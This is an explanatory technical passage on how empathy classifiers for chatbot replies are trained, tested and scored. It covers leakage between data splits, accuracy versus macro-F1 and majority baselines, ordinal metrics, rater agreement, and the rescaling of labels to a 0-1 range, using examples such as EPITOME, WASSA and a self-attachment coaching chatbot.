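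The combined vectors *H* go to two output heads. One uses the vector of a marker at the start of the reply to predict the level. The other looks at every token and predicts whether a rater would have highlighted it as a reason for the rating. The model learns both tasks together:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 \times \mathcal{L}_{\text{level}} + 0.5 \times \mathcal{L}_{\text{highlight}}$$

Both parts are cross-entropy losses, and the loss for the highlights has half the weight of the loss for the level. Sharma and colleagues trained three separate models of this kind, one each for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. Learning the highlights improved the predicted levels only slightly. Its main benefit is to show people which words the model marked as support for a rating.

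The attention layer mattered most for one of the rare labels. When Sharma and colleagues replaced it by joining the two sets of vectors end to end, accuracy for emotional reactions on Reddit fell from 79% to 76%, but macro-F1 fell from 74 to 53. You would expect such a drop if the model had almost stopped predicting strong reactions, which make up only 5% of the data.

**The DeBERTa classifiers.** Shi and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens and tried two main output heads. The first divides empathy into five levels and uses cross-entropy. The second predicts a continuous score *f*(*s*) for a text *s*, and uses the squared difference from the human rating *r*:

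$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mse}} = \big(f(s) - r\big)^2$$

Unlike cross-entropy, squared error depends on how far the predicted score is from the label. A prediction that is off by 0.4 adds four times as much to the loss as one that is off by 0.2.

For another version, they added a contrastive loss, which trains a model by comparing texts. They adapted it from Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*. A language model writes a more empathetic version of each response, *s*<sub>+</sub>, and a less empathetic one, *s*<sub>−</sub>. The full loss is:

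$$\mathcal{L} = \big(f(s) - r\big)^2 - \log\frac{e^{\beta f(s_+)}}{e^{\beta f(s_+)} + e^{\beta f(s)} + e^{\beta f(s_-)}} - \log\frac{e^{\beta f(s)}}{e^{\beta f(s)} + e^{\beta f(s_-)}}$$

The first term keeps the score for the original close to the human rating. The second is small when the more empathetic version scores well above the other two, and the third is small when the original scores well above the less empathetic version. The constant β, which Shi and colleagues set to 10, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between scores.

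If all three texts score 0.5, the two contrastive terms add up to 1.79. The sum falls to 0.27 for scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and to 0.04 for scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so wider gaps keep lowering the loss. Only the original has a human rating to constrain its score, so the more empathetic version can score above 1, the top of the scale. If the original is rated 1 and its score matches, the more empathetic version has to score above 1 to be ranked correctly.

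Adding the contrastive loss reduced the correlation with human ratings on the validation set from 0.82 to 0.69. This may be acceptable for choosing the better of two replies, but it is a drawback when scoring the empathy of a single reply.

Shayegani and colleagues trained only the output head and kept the rest of the model fixed, which makes sense when only 672 conversations have human ratings. Shi and colleagues had enough data to adjust the whole model. About 95% of their training examples came from EmpatheticDialogues and the WASSA competitions, and the rest came from SENSE-7, in which people rated the chatbot they were talking to. Shi and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1, but the ratings still mix writers' own feelings, outsiders' impressions and users' reactions.

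### Leakage between training and test sets

A test is too easy if its items closely resemble those in the training set. This is called leakage, and it can happen even when no item appears in both sets.

The coach's 1,100 labelled lines are rewritings of 45 base utterances, or about 24 for each. A random 80-10-10 split would put around 20 of the 24 in the training set and two or three in the test set. Suppose most rewritings of one base utterance are labelled 2 because it responds to bad news, and most rewritings of another are labelled 0 because it only gives an instruction. A model could then get many test lines right by recognising the base utterance, without learning much about what makes one rewriting more empathetic than another. It could also rely on writers' favourite phrases, which could easily appear in both sets because the writers contributed about 11 rewritings each to the full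 dataset.

A grouped split prevents the first problem by keeping all the rewritings of a base utterance in the same set. For the coach, this would mean about 36 base utterances for training and four or five each for validation and testing. The result would depend heavily on which four or five were in the test set, so repeating the training and testing with different groups and averaging the results would be better.

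Alazraki's thesis and the later paper by Alazraki and colleagues give the proportions of the split but don't say whether it was random or grouped. The dataset and code are public, so other researchers could retrain the model with a grouped split and see how far its accuracy falls.

A random split may be the more realistic test for the coaching chatbot, which only recombines sentences from rewritings of the same 45 base utterances. Its classifier therefore never has to score a new kind of line. The 80% figure would be misleading mainly as a measure of how well the model scores other text.

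Xu and Jiang used a grouped split, assigning whole conversations to the training or test set before dividing them into turns. They averaged the results over five different splits.

Combining datasets can cause leakage in another way. The training data of Shi and colleagues includes the 2023 and 2024 rounds of WASSA. The 2023 round has 792 essays for training and 208 for validation, which add up to the 1,000 training essays in the 2024 round. The conversation turns in the same two 2023 sets add up to 11,176, close to the 11,166 in 2024. These matches strongly suggest that the 2024 training set reuses the 2023 data, including its validation items. Unless Shi and colleagues removed the duplicates, about a third of their validation set was also in their training set, and the 0.82 correlation is too high. This problem wouldn't affect their main conclusions, which they base on a separate test with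 new replies and new raters.

A test can overstate a model's accuracy if its data comes from the same source as the training data, even when the two sets share no items. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes an empathy model trained on people's preferences between replies. The model was 93.3% accurate on new examples from the people who had labelled its training data, but only 69.0% accurate when a different language model, Kimi-K2, had written the replies.

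### Fine-tuning or prompting

Developers can avoid training altogether by giving an LLM judge a definition of empathy and asking it to rate the reply. Xu and Jiang compared the two approaches on EPITOME's Reddit replies:

| Method | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 77.0 | 88.9% |
| EPITOME's own design | 71.4 | 85.8% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 45.4 | 65.1% |
| GPT-4, one example per level | 45.5 | 61.3% |

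GPT-4 did very badly here. Answering 0 every time would have been right for 68% of the labels.

Part of the gap comes from the information each model had. The fine-tuned models had learned from about 2,500 replies labelled by the same group of raters as the test set, so they could pick up those raters' habits, such as hardly ever giving a 1 for interpretations. GPT-4 had a short definition and at most three examples. Xu and Jiang also acknowledge that they tested only one commercial model, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

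Later judges have done much better, though on different tests. In the 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues, LLMs given detailed guidance and scored examples agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Shi and colleagues then compared judges with fine-tuned classifiers on new pairs of replies. Neither had seen any labels from the test's raters. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people about which reply was more empathetic in 79.7% of cases, GPT-4o in 77.9%, and the best fine-tuned classifier in 78.0%. Both judges were more than a year old by then, so newer ones may well do better than the classifiers.

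These results don't show that a modern judge would beat 77.0 on EPITOME's labels, since predicting an exact level is harder than choosing between two replies. Fine-tuning still makes sense for developers who have thousands of labels and want to reproduce those raters' judgements. For developers without such labels, a prompted judge is now a reasonable choice and needs no training. A small classifier is usually faster and cheaper to run, which matters when a chatbot has to score several candidates before each reply. Its scoring also stays consistent for as long as its developers keep it, whereas a company can change or withdraw its commercial judge.

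## What accuracy and macro-F1 measure

Papers on empathy classifiers usually report two test results, accuracy and macro-F1. Alazraki and colleagues report an accuracy of 80.18% and a macro-F1 of 80.66% for the self-attachment coach's classifier. Both are calculated by comparing the model's answers with the human labels, but they weight mistakes differently. To interpret either number, you need to know how common each label is and how well a much simpler method would do.

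### Counting right and wrong answers

A confusion matrix is a table that shows how often the model gave each answer to items with each human label. This invented one covers 100 replies:

| Human label | Model: 0 | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 5 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 68 | 25 | 7 | 100 |

Accuracy is the number of correct answers, which lie on the diagonal, divided by the number of items. Here it is (54 + 16 + 4) ÷ 100, or 74%.

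Precision and recall describe one level at a time. For a level *k*, let *C<sub>k</sub>* be the number of replies to which both the model and the humans gave *k*, *M<sub>k</sub>* the number to which the model gave *k*, and *H<sub>k</sub>* the number to which the humans gave *k*:

$$\text{precision}_k = \frac{C_k}{M_k}, \qquad \text{recall}_k = \frac{C_k}{H_k}$$

The model scored seven replies as 2, and humans had given four of those the same score, so its precision for level 2 is 57%. Humans scored ten replies as 2 in total, and the model found four of them, so its recall is 40%. A developer who shows users only replies scored as 2 needs high precision, while a researcher who wants to find every strongly empathetic reply in a forum needs high recall.

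F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one. A model therefore can't get a high F1 by doing well on only precision or only recall. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all *K* levels:

$$F1_k = \frac{2 \times \text{precision}_k \times \text{recall}_k}{\text{precision}_k + \text{recall}_k} = \frac{2C_k}{M_k + H_k}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F1_k$$

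| Level | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The average of the last column is 0.63, which most papers would write as 63. It is lower than the accuracy because the ten replies labelled 2 together count as much as the sixty labelled 0, and the model does worst on those ten.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that the second form of the F1 formula counts both kinds of error about a level equally. Giving a 2 to a reply that doesn't deserve it lowers the F1 for level 2 as much as failing to give a 2 to one that does. In the coach, however, the first mistake can show a user an unempathetic line, while the second only makes the software less likely to pick one good line out of several candidates.

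Both metrics also depend on the mix of labels in the test set. Suppose the classifier in the example kept making the same proportion of mistakes at each level, but the test set had 60 replies at every level. It would get 110 of the 180 right, so its accuracy would fall from 74% to 61% and its macro-F1 from 63 to 60. The classifier would be no worse, so it's risky to compare accuracy figures from different datasets.

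*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) examines two formulas that researchers both call macro-F1. One is the formula above. The other averages precision and recall separately across the levels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the invented table they give 63.2 and 63.9, but the gap can be larger, and the two formulas sometimes rank classifiers differently.

### Always giving the same answer

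The majority baseline gives every item the most common label, regardless of its text, so its accuracy equals that label's share of the test set. A useless classifier can therefore have high accuracy when one label is very common, which *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) discusses as the "accuracy paradox".

Macro-F1 is harder to inflate in this way. The baseline's recall for the common level is 1, since it finds every such item, and its precision is *p*. Its F1 for that level is therefore 2*p*/(1 + *p*). It never gets an item right at the other levels, so their F1 is 0. With three levels:

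$$\text{accuracy} = p, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The baseline's macro-F1 can't exceed 33.3, however common the label is. In the invented example it would be 25, with an accuracy of 60%.

EPITOME's explorations labels are a more extreme case. Most Reddit replies don't ask about the other person's feelings at all. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) report in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* that always guessing the most common label gives 83.90% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 30.41. The formula gives the same macro-F1 when *p* is 0.839.

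The formula can also help identify models that have learned nothing. Sharma and colleagues tested two older kinds of neural network on explorations, and both got 85.58% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 30.74 on the Reddit replies. The formula gives these scores if 85.58% of the test labels were 0 and the networks predicted 0 every time. On TalkLife, both networks got 73.40% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 28.22, which also fit the formula. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the low macro-F1 scores pointed to a failure to tell the levels apart.

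The EPITOME paper compares its model with seven other trained models, including the two networks that apparently always answered 0. The only guessing baseline it gives is 33% accuracy, the expected result of guessing randomly among three levels. EPITOME's model reached 92.61% on the Reddit explorations, about 60 points above that baseline but only 7 points above the two networks. Those 7 points are still a real improvement, since they remove about half of the networks' errors.

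Some newer papers make this comparison easier. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) trains classifiers to predict whether a patient's question calls for an empathetic reply. It compares them with random guessing, always answering yes, always answering no, and an OpenAI reasoning model given only a short definition. It also includes two classical methods based on word frequencies, which help show whether a large pretrained model was needed.

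### When the two metrics disagree

Lee and colleagues built a deliberately simple model to compare with EPITOME's. It measures how similar each sentence in a reply is to phrases that EPITOME's raters had highlighted as empathetic, and a small classifier turns the similarities into a level. It never sees the message that the reply answers. On Reddit, the results were:

| | Similarity model: accuracy | Similarity model: macro-F1 | EPITOME's model: accuracy | EPITOME's model: macro-F1 |
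|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 88.26% | 59.52 | 79.43% | 74.46 |
| Interpretations | 92.71% | 62.73 | 84.04% | 62.60 |
| Explorations | 95.27% | 61.47 | 92.61% | 72.58 |

These results are from 2020 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. EPITOME's classifier is still in use, though. *RE-LLM* (2026), for example, uses it to score a voice assistant's replies for emotional reactions and explorations.

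On emotional reactions, the similarity model scores 9 points higher on accuracy and 15 points lower on macro-F1. This could be because it almost never predicts a strong reaction. Only about 5% of the Reddit replies have that label, so never predicting it would lower accuracy by at most about 5 points but would reduce one of the three F1 scores to 0. If the other two averaged about 90, macro-F1 would be about 60.

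The comparison is only approximate because EPITOME had no official division into training and test sets. Lee and colleagues averaged their model's results over ten random splits and copied EPITOME's results from the 2020 paper. The difference between 62.73 and 62.60 on interpretations therefore does not show that either model is better. The gaps on emotional reactions are probably too large for the choice of test set to explain.

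A later study shows the same effect with the full counts. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, retrained EPITOME's classifier on the Reddit data and tested it on 617 replies. For interpretations, the confusion matrix was:

| Human label | Model: none | Model: weak | Model: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 276 | 0 | 49 |
| Weak | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Strong | 38 | 0 | 231 |

The interpretations model never predicted "weak", yet its accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 79.1% for the emotional reactions model, which used all three levels. Its macro-F1 was lower, at 55.8 compared with 73.8. Accuracy alone would make the interpretations model look better and would not show that it used only two of the three levels.

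Macro-F1 is better than accuracy at revealing that a model never predicts a particular level, but it gives every level equal weight, regardless of how much that level matters. A model that never predicts strong emotional reactions is a poor tool for finding the warmest reply, while one that never predicts weak interpretations may do little harm, because EPITOME's raters hardly used that label. The F1 for each level is therefore useful alongside the average.

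### Why F1 suits rating scales badly

Accuracy and F1 were designed for categories such as "spam" and "not spam", but empathy labels are usually points on a scale. Kumar and colleagues argue that this makes F1 misleading for subjective ratings, even when researchers calculate it correctly.

F1 gives no credit for near misses. If experts rate a reply 6 out of 7, a model that rates it 5 scores no better than one that rates it 1. F1 also depends on the length of the scale, because a longer scale offers more ways to be slightly wrong. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 on EPITOME's three-level questions and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's 7-point questions. But they agreed more on Perceived Empathy when measured by mean weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for chance (0.60, compared with 0.46 for EPITOME).

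Researchers sometimes divide a long rating scale into two groups, such as 1 to 3 and 4 to 7. The result can then depend almost entirely on where they divide it. For one Perceived Empathy question, about how far a reply would make someone feel accepted, the F1 between one expert and the crowd was 16.4 on the full scale. With two groups, it ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on the cut-off. Every Perceived Empathy question had some cut-off that produced an F1 of 100. A very low cut-off can do this because raters place nearly all replies above it, so their labels match even if their full-scale ratings differ.

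This is a strong argument against choosing a cut-off after seeing the results, but a weaker one against a cut-off that has a practical purpose. A developer who plans to block every reply rated below 3 needs to know how well the model separates those replies from the rest, and F1 at that cut-off is a reasonable way to measure this.

Kumar and colleagues also object that a model can get a high F1 by predicting a very common label, and that F1 penalizes mistakes on rare labels too heavily. The first objection is true of an F1 that weights each level by how common it is. Under macro-F1, a model that always predicts the most common label can score at most 33.3 on a three-level scale. The second objection applies to macro-F1, but whether the penalty is too heavy depends on how much the rare labels matter.

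### Measures that give credit for being close

Several other measures take account of how far apart the model's answer and the human label are. Weighted kappa is one of them. Correlation measures whether replies with higher human ratings also tend to get higher scores from the model. Mean absolute error is the average distance in points on the scale, where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score for item *i* and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the human label:

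$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Within-one accuracy is the share of items on which the model is at most one level away from the label.

Because Jisun published the confusion matrices for both models, it is possible to work out all of these measures from the counts. The accuracy and macro-F1 below are Jisun's own figures, and the other four follow from the matrices:

| Measure | Emotional reactions | Interpretations |
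|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 73.8 | 55.8 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Correlation | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Within-one accuracy | 98.7% | 85.9% |

The interpretations model and the emotional reactions model each do better on three measures. The interpretations model makes fewer mistakes (110 compared with 129), but 87 of them confuse "none" with "strong", compared with only 8 for the emotional reactions model. This is why the interpretations model has a larger mean absolute error and lower within-one accuracy.

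Weighted kappa also penalises large mistakes, but the interpretations model scores higher on it. Almost all the interpretations labels are 0 or 2, so random answers would be two levels out much more often than they would be for emotional reactions, and the interpretations model therefore improves more on chance. Mean absolute error shows how far wrong a typical score will be, while kappa is more useful for judging how much the model has learned.

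Within-one accuracy is almost useless on a three-level scale, because a model that always picks the middle level would score 100%. It is more useful on a 7-point scale. Correlation ignores constant error, so a model that rates every reply one point too high can still correlate perfectly with the human labels.

Papers can make up for this by reporting the size of the errors as well as the correlation. *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.85 and a mean squared error of 0.12 for a model that scores spoken replies from 1 to 5. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, so the model's scores are typically around a third of a point from the labels. The correlation shows that they put the replies in roughly the right order.

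### When the raters disagree

All of these measures treat the human label as correct. If another equally good rater would have given a different label, some of the model's "mistakes" are differences of opinion, and no model can avoid them all.

Suppose half the replies in a test set are so clear that every rater would give the same label. On the other half, 70% of raters would choose one level and 30% another, and the test label comes from one rater picked at random. The best possible model would always choose the more popular level, so it would be right on all of the clear replies and 70% of the others, for an accuracy of 85%. A model that scored 95% on a large test set of this kind would probably have learned the habits of particular raters or been trained on some of the test items. Its higher score would not mean that it measured empathy better.

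Correlation has a similar limit. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.64 and their errors are independent and equally large, a model that perfectly predicted the average score of a very large panel would correlate at only √0.64, or 0.8, with either rater. Averaging several raters' scores makes the test labels more reliable and raises this limit.

Sharma and colleagues report the raters' agreement as kappa but the model's performance as accuracy and macro-F1, so readers can't compare the two directly. Jisun's counts allow a rough comparison. On interpretations, the retrained model's unweighted kappa with the human labels works out at 0.65. EPITOME's trained raters agreed with each other at 0.69, averaged over the whole dataset. The two figures don't cover the same set of replies, and the raters' figure also includes questions other than interpretations. Still, they suggest that the model matches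 a rater's labels nearly as well as another trained rater would, so there may not be much room to improve on 82% accuracy with these labels.

This is also the model that never predicts "weak", so a model can come close to the raters' level of agreement without using the scale as they do. Because "weak" is rare, never predicting it may lower kappa only slightly, and the same is true of accuracy.

The expert benchmark that Kumar and colleagues recommend does not treat any one set of labels as the truth. But it requires several ratings per item, and most replies in EPITOME have only one.

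### What the coach's 80% means

The coach's classifier gave the official label to 89 of 111 test lines. With so few lines, luck could easily have moved the result by several points. Alazraki and colleagues don't give a margin of error, but the standard Wilson formula provides one from the number of test lines *n* and the observed accuracy *a*, with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

$$\frac{a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

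For 89 out of 111, this gives a range of roughly 72% to 87%. That range is probably too favourable, because the developers chose the best of eight versions by its test result, and many of the test lines are rewritings of the same base utterance. The formula assumes that the model was chosen before testing and that the test lines are independent of each other and of the training set. Narrowing the margin to about 2 points either way would take some 1,500 test lines, more than the developers labelled for the whole project.

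The macro-F1 of 80.66% is more reassuring. It is so close to the accuracy that the model can't be doing well only on the most common level. A three-level model that never predicted one of its levels could have a macro-F1 of at most 66.7%. Even if the coach's classifier were perfect on two levels, it would need an F1 of at least 42% on the third to reach this average.

The paper doesn't compare the empathy classifier with any baseline, but Alazraki's thesis does. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, used only the words in each line, weighted by how distinctive they were. It got 73 answers right, 16 fewer than T5, for an accuracy of 65.77% and a macro-F1 of 65.78%. The pretrained model therefore seems to have been worth using, though a method that ignores word order could already label most lines correctly. The paper also doesn't say how common each label was, so the accuracy of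 the majority baseline is unknown. That baseline's macro-F1 can't have been above 33.3%, which the classifier easily beats.

The same accuracy and macro-F1 could result from different kinds of mistakes on the other 22 lines, and a confusion matrix would show which kinds the classifier made. Users might never notice if most were slightly empathetic lines that it scored 2. But if raters found several of the lines completely unempathetic, the classifier could rank those above better candidates.

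The paper gives no figure for how far the three raters agreed, although the developers had the ratings needed to calculate one. They could have compared each volunteer's labels with the other's and then with the model's. A model that matches the majority label on 80% of lines would be close to the best anyone could expect if the volunteers matched on 65%, but would have considerable room to improve if they matched on 95%. Alazraki's remark that the raters rarely agreed suggests that the first case is closer to the truth, but doesn't show whether they were usually one level apart or two.

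The developers also tested the classifier only on rewritings from their own dataset, but the chatbot mostly uses lines the software assembled from several people's sentences. Alazraki and colleagues acknowledge that some of these lines repeat themselves or combine conflicting sentences. Such a line can contain three sympathetic sentences and still sound odd. Asking the same raters to label a few hundred assembled lines would have shown whether the 80% figure holds for the text users see.

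## How predicted labels become scores between 0 and 1

A classifier's output is usually a level on its raters' scale, such as 2 out of 2. Developers often convert it to a number between 0 and 1 so that they can combine datasets or add the result to other scores. The usual formula subtracts the lowest possible rating from the rating *r* and divides by the length of the scale:

$$s = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

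Alazraki and colleagues score the self-attachment coach's lines by dividing the predicted label (0, 1 or 2) by 2, so a line can score only 0, 0.5 or 1. The software compares 15 candidate lines at a time, so at least five of them must have the same empathy score.

The division also discards the model's confidence. A line scores 1 if the model gives level 2 a probability of 0.98, but it also scores 1 if the probabilities are 0.40 for level 2, 0.35 for level 1 and 0.25 for level 0.

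Dividing by 2 assumes that the step from "not empathetic" to "slightly empathetic" is as large as the step from "slightly empathetic" to "strongly empathetic", but nobody asked the raters whether it was. This assumption doesn't affect which of two replies scores higher, but it can affect which of two chatbots has the higher average. If one chatbot gives two slightly empathetic replies and another gives one unempathetic and one strongly empathetic reply, both average 0.5. If a slightly empathetic reply were worth 0.7, the first chatbot would average 0.7 and score higher than the second. If it were worth 0.3, the first would average 0.3 and score lower.

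### Putting different scales on one range

To combine ratings from several projects, Shi and colleagues convert a rating *r* on a 1-to-5 scale to (*r* − 1)/4 and a rating on a 1-to-7 scale to (*r* − 1)/6. A 4 on the 5-point scale becomes 0.75, while a 4 on the 7-point scale becomes 0.5. On the validation set, their five-level classifier was wrong by 0.124 on average, which is about half a point on a 5-point scale or three quarters of a point on a 7-point scale.

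The formula gives the ends of every scale the same scores, but their wording differs. Raters of the WASSA conversations used a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). In the prompt that Suh and colleagues wrote for an LLM judge, 1 means "very poor", 3 means "neutral" and 5 means "very good". A plain, correct answer to a factual question could reasonably get a 1 on the first scale, which converts to 0, and a 3 on the second, which converts to 0.5.

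Researchers disagree on where the WASSA conversation scale starts. Barriere and colleagues describe it as 1 to 5 with a "not applicable" option, while *Turn-Level Empathy Prediction Using Psychological Indicators* (2024), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes it as 0 to 5. Lahnala and colleagues list a minimum of 0 in the data. The zeros probably stand for "not applicable".

Shi and colleagues raise any rating below 1 to 1 before converting it, so a turn to which empathy didn't apply gets the same score as one with no empathy. This doesn't correct averages that include a 0 for "not applicable" but are still above 1. If two raters gave a turn a 3 and the third chose "not applicable", the average would be 2 and the score 0.25. Without the third rater, the average would be 3 and the score 0.5.

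### Using the probabilities

The five-level classifier that Shi and colleagues trained keeps some of the information that the coach throws away. Its levels run from 0 to 4, and its score is the average level, weighted by the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* that the model gives to each level *k*, divided by 4:

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{4} k\,p_k$$

Take two replies for which level 3 is the most likely:

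| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Top level ÷ 4 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Reply B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

For reply A, the weighted score is (2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.80. The weighted score separates the replies because, beyond the most likely label, the model assigns most of the remaining probability to a higher label for A and to lower labels for B. The coach's developers could have done something similar, since T5 also assigns a probability to each possible label.

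The weighted score still assumes equal steps between levels and, like an average of several people's ratings, it can hide a sharp split. A reply scores 0.5 whether the classifier assigns all the probability to level 2 or splits it evenly between levels 0 and 4.

The score's accuracy also depends on whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often each label is correct. If a calibrated model gives level 3 a probability of 0.6 for each of 100 replies, about 60 of them should have that label. Neural networks are often overconfident. If a model gives level 4 a probability of 0.9 and level 3 a probability of 0.1, but the true frequencies for such replies are 0.6 and 0.4, its score is 0.975 when it should be 0.90. Shi and colleagues measured their classifier's accuracy, average error and correlation with human labels, none of which tests calibration directly.

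### What a pooled score mixes

The 45,283 training examples that Shi and colleagues put on one scale break down as follows:

| Source | Original scale | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| WASSA conversations | 1 to 5 | 44% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 1 to 5 | 43% |
| WASSA essays | 1 to 7 | 8% |
| SENSE-7 | 1 to 5 | 5% |

These labels mix writers' own feelings (the essays), outsiders' impressions (the WASSA conversations) and users' reactions (SENSE-7). The second row is harder to interpret because, as Lahnala and colleagues point out, EmpatheticDialogues has no empathy labels of its own. People or software must have added the ratings later, and Shi and colleagues' dataset table doesn't give the source of those ratings.

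Suppose someone writes "It's awful what happened to those families" and rates their own concern 6 out of 7, while outsiders rate the same words 3 out of 5. Converted to a 0-to-1 scale, these labels are 0.83 and 0.5. A model trained on both with squared error would do best by predicting about 0.67, which matches neither the writer's rating nor the outsiders'.

*Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022) collected three kinds of rating for the conversations that WASSA later used, to check how closely they matched: writers' reports of their own empathy, their partners' impressions of it, and outsiders' ratings of the turns. Writers' reports correlated with partners' impressions at only 0.125 for the person who started the conversation and 0.35 for the other. Outsiders' ratings correlated with partners' impressions at 0.13 and had no significant correlation with writers'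 reports. Noise probably explains some of this weakness, because the outsiders agreed poorly with each other (an alpha of 0.27). The writers were also reporting their feelings about a news story, and they didn't have to show those feelings to their partner. But the correlations are far too low to treat the three ratings as measurements of the same thing.

The datasets also have different averages. Based on figures from Lahnala and colleagues, essays in the WASSA series average 4.26 out of 7, or 0.54 after conversion, while conversation turns average 2.09 out of 5, or about 0.27. A model can therefore reduce its error just by distinguishing essays from chat messages. The difference also inflates the pooled validation correlation of 0.82, because predicting the dataset average for every text would already give a positive correlation.

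Lahnala and colleagues found that training on one empathy task before another rarely improved performance significantly and often made it worse. This is a reason to be wary of pooling, although pooling trains on the tasks together rather than in sequence. However, Shi and colleagues' pooled classifiers picked the more empathetic of two new replies about as often as LLM judges did. Pooled classifiers can apparently still compare replies, but it is hard to say what a score of 0.6 means.

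### Scores above 1

Unlike the weighted score, a regression model's score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The model's last step multiplies the values it has calculated by learned weights and adds them up, without limiting the total. Training on labels between 0 and 1 makes scores outside that range less likely but doesn't rule them out. The contrastive loss pushes scores further out because it rewards wide gaps between them. With this loss, the chatbot Qwen3-8B's replies to everyday questions scored 1.23 on average.

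The simplest remedy is clipping, which changes every score above 1 to 1 and every score below 0 to 0. But replies that scored 1.05 and 1.30 then both score 1, so their ranking is lost.

Shi and colleagues tried to leave some room at each end by squeezing the training labels into a narrower range:

$$t = 0.2 + 0.6\,r$$

Each label is first converted to the 0-to-1 range, giving *r*, and then compressed using *s* = 0.2 + 0.6*r*. A label of 0 becomes 0.2, 0.5 stays the same and 1 becomes 0.8. A prediction can then exceed the highest label by 0.2 before it is clipped. The predictions were clipped, but the paper doesn't describe stretching them back to the original range with (*s* − 0.2)/0.6. Without that step, a perfect prediction for a text with the highest rating is 0.8.

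Even with the extra room, Qwen3-8B's replies to everyday questions averaged 0.97 under this version, well above the highest training label and close to the limit of 1. After Qwen3-8B was trained to be warmer, the average rose by only 0.01, compared with 0.07 under the version without squeezing or clipping. A ceiling could explain the smaller rise, but the two versions are separately trained models and could differ for other reasons.

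Squeezing the labels also made the classifier worse at choosing between replies, even though it keeps the labels in the same order. The classifier's agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 70.2% overall, and from 82.5% to 61.5% on questions with a checkable answer. The contrastive loss may have had too much influence, because squeezing makes the differences between labels smaller, which reduces the squared error, while the contrastive loss still rewards gaps as wide as before. Clipping could also have turned some correct choices into ties.

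### The same replies under six evaluators

Shi and colleagues used four trained classifiers and two LLM judges to score another chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B, on its replies to two kinds of questions. Some were everyday questions, such as what to do after packing all the forks before a move, and others had a checkable answer, such as how many flowers someone had planted.

| Evaluator | Everyday questions | Checkable questions |
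|---|---|---|
| Five-level classifier | 0.815 | 0.839 |
| Regression | 0.764 | 0.839 |
| Regression with contrastive loss | 1.003 | 0.955 |
| The same, with squeezed labels and clipping | 0.841 | 0.824 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.646 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.529 | 0.172 |

The everyday replies score from 0.53 to 1.00, although every row describes the same text. Someone who saw only the first and last rows might think they described two chatbots, one very empathetic and one mediocre. A rule such as "show only replies above 0.7" would also mean something different for each evaluator.

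Different scales can't easily explain the whole disagreement. Both judges score the checkable answers far below the everyday ones, while the five-level classifier and the plain regression model score the checkable answers slightly higher. Adding a constant to all of one evaluator's scores, or multiplying them by a positive constant, could make its average match another's on one kind of question, but it could not change which kind scores higher.

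Shi and colleagues therefore advise comparing scores only within one evaluator. On the everyday questions, all six evaluators gave higher scores to a version of Llama trained to be warmer. The increase ranged from 0.024 for the five-level classifier to 0.164 for regression with contrastive loss, but the second increase may be larger simply because that evaluator's scores are more spread out. Dividing each increase by the standard deviation of that evaluator's scores, a measure of their spread, would give a fairer comparison.

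### When rescaling changes the ranking

Dividing by 2, converting from a 1-to-5 scale and compressing finished scores into a narrower range all keep replies in the same order, as does any other formula that gives a higher result for a higher input. A developer who only wants the reply with the highest empathy score will therefore get the same reply with or without these conversions.

Clipping and rounding never reverse the order of two replies, but they create ties. *Turn-Level Empathy Prediction Using Psychological Indicators* rounded the WASSA averages to whole numbers for training, so turns with averages of 1.67 and 2.33 both became a 2. It used the unrounded averages for the correlation test.

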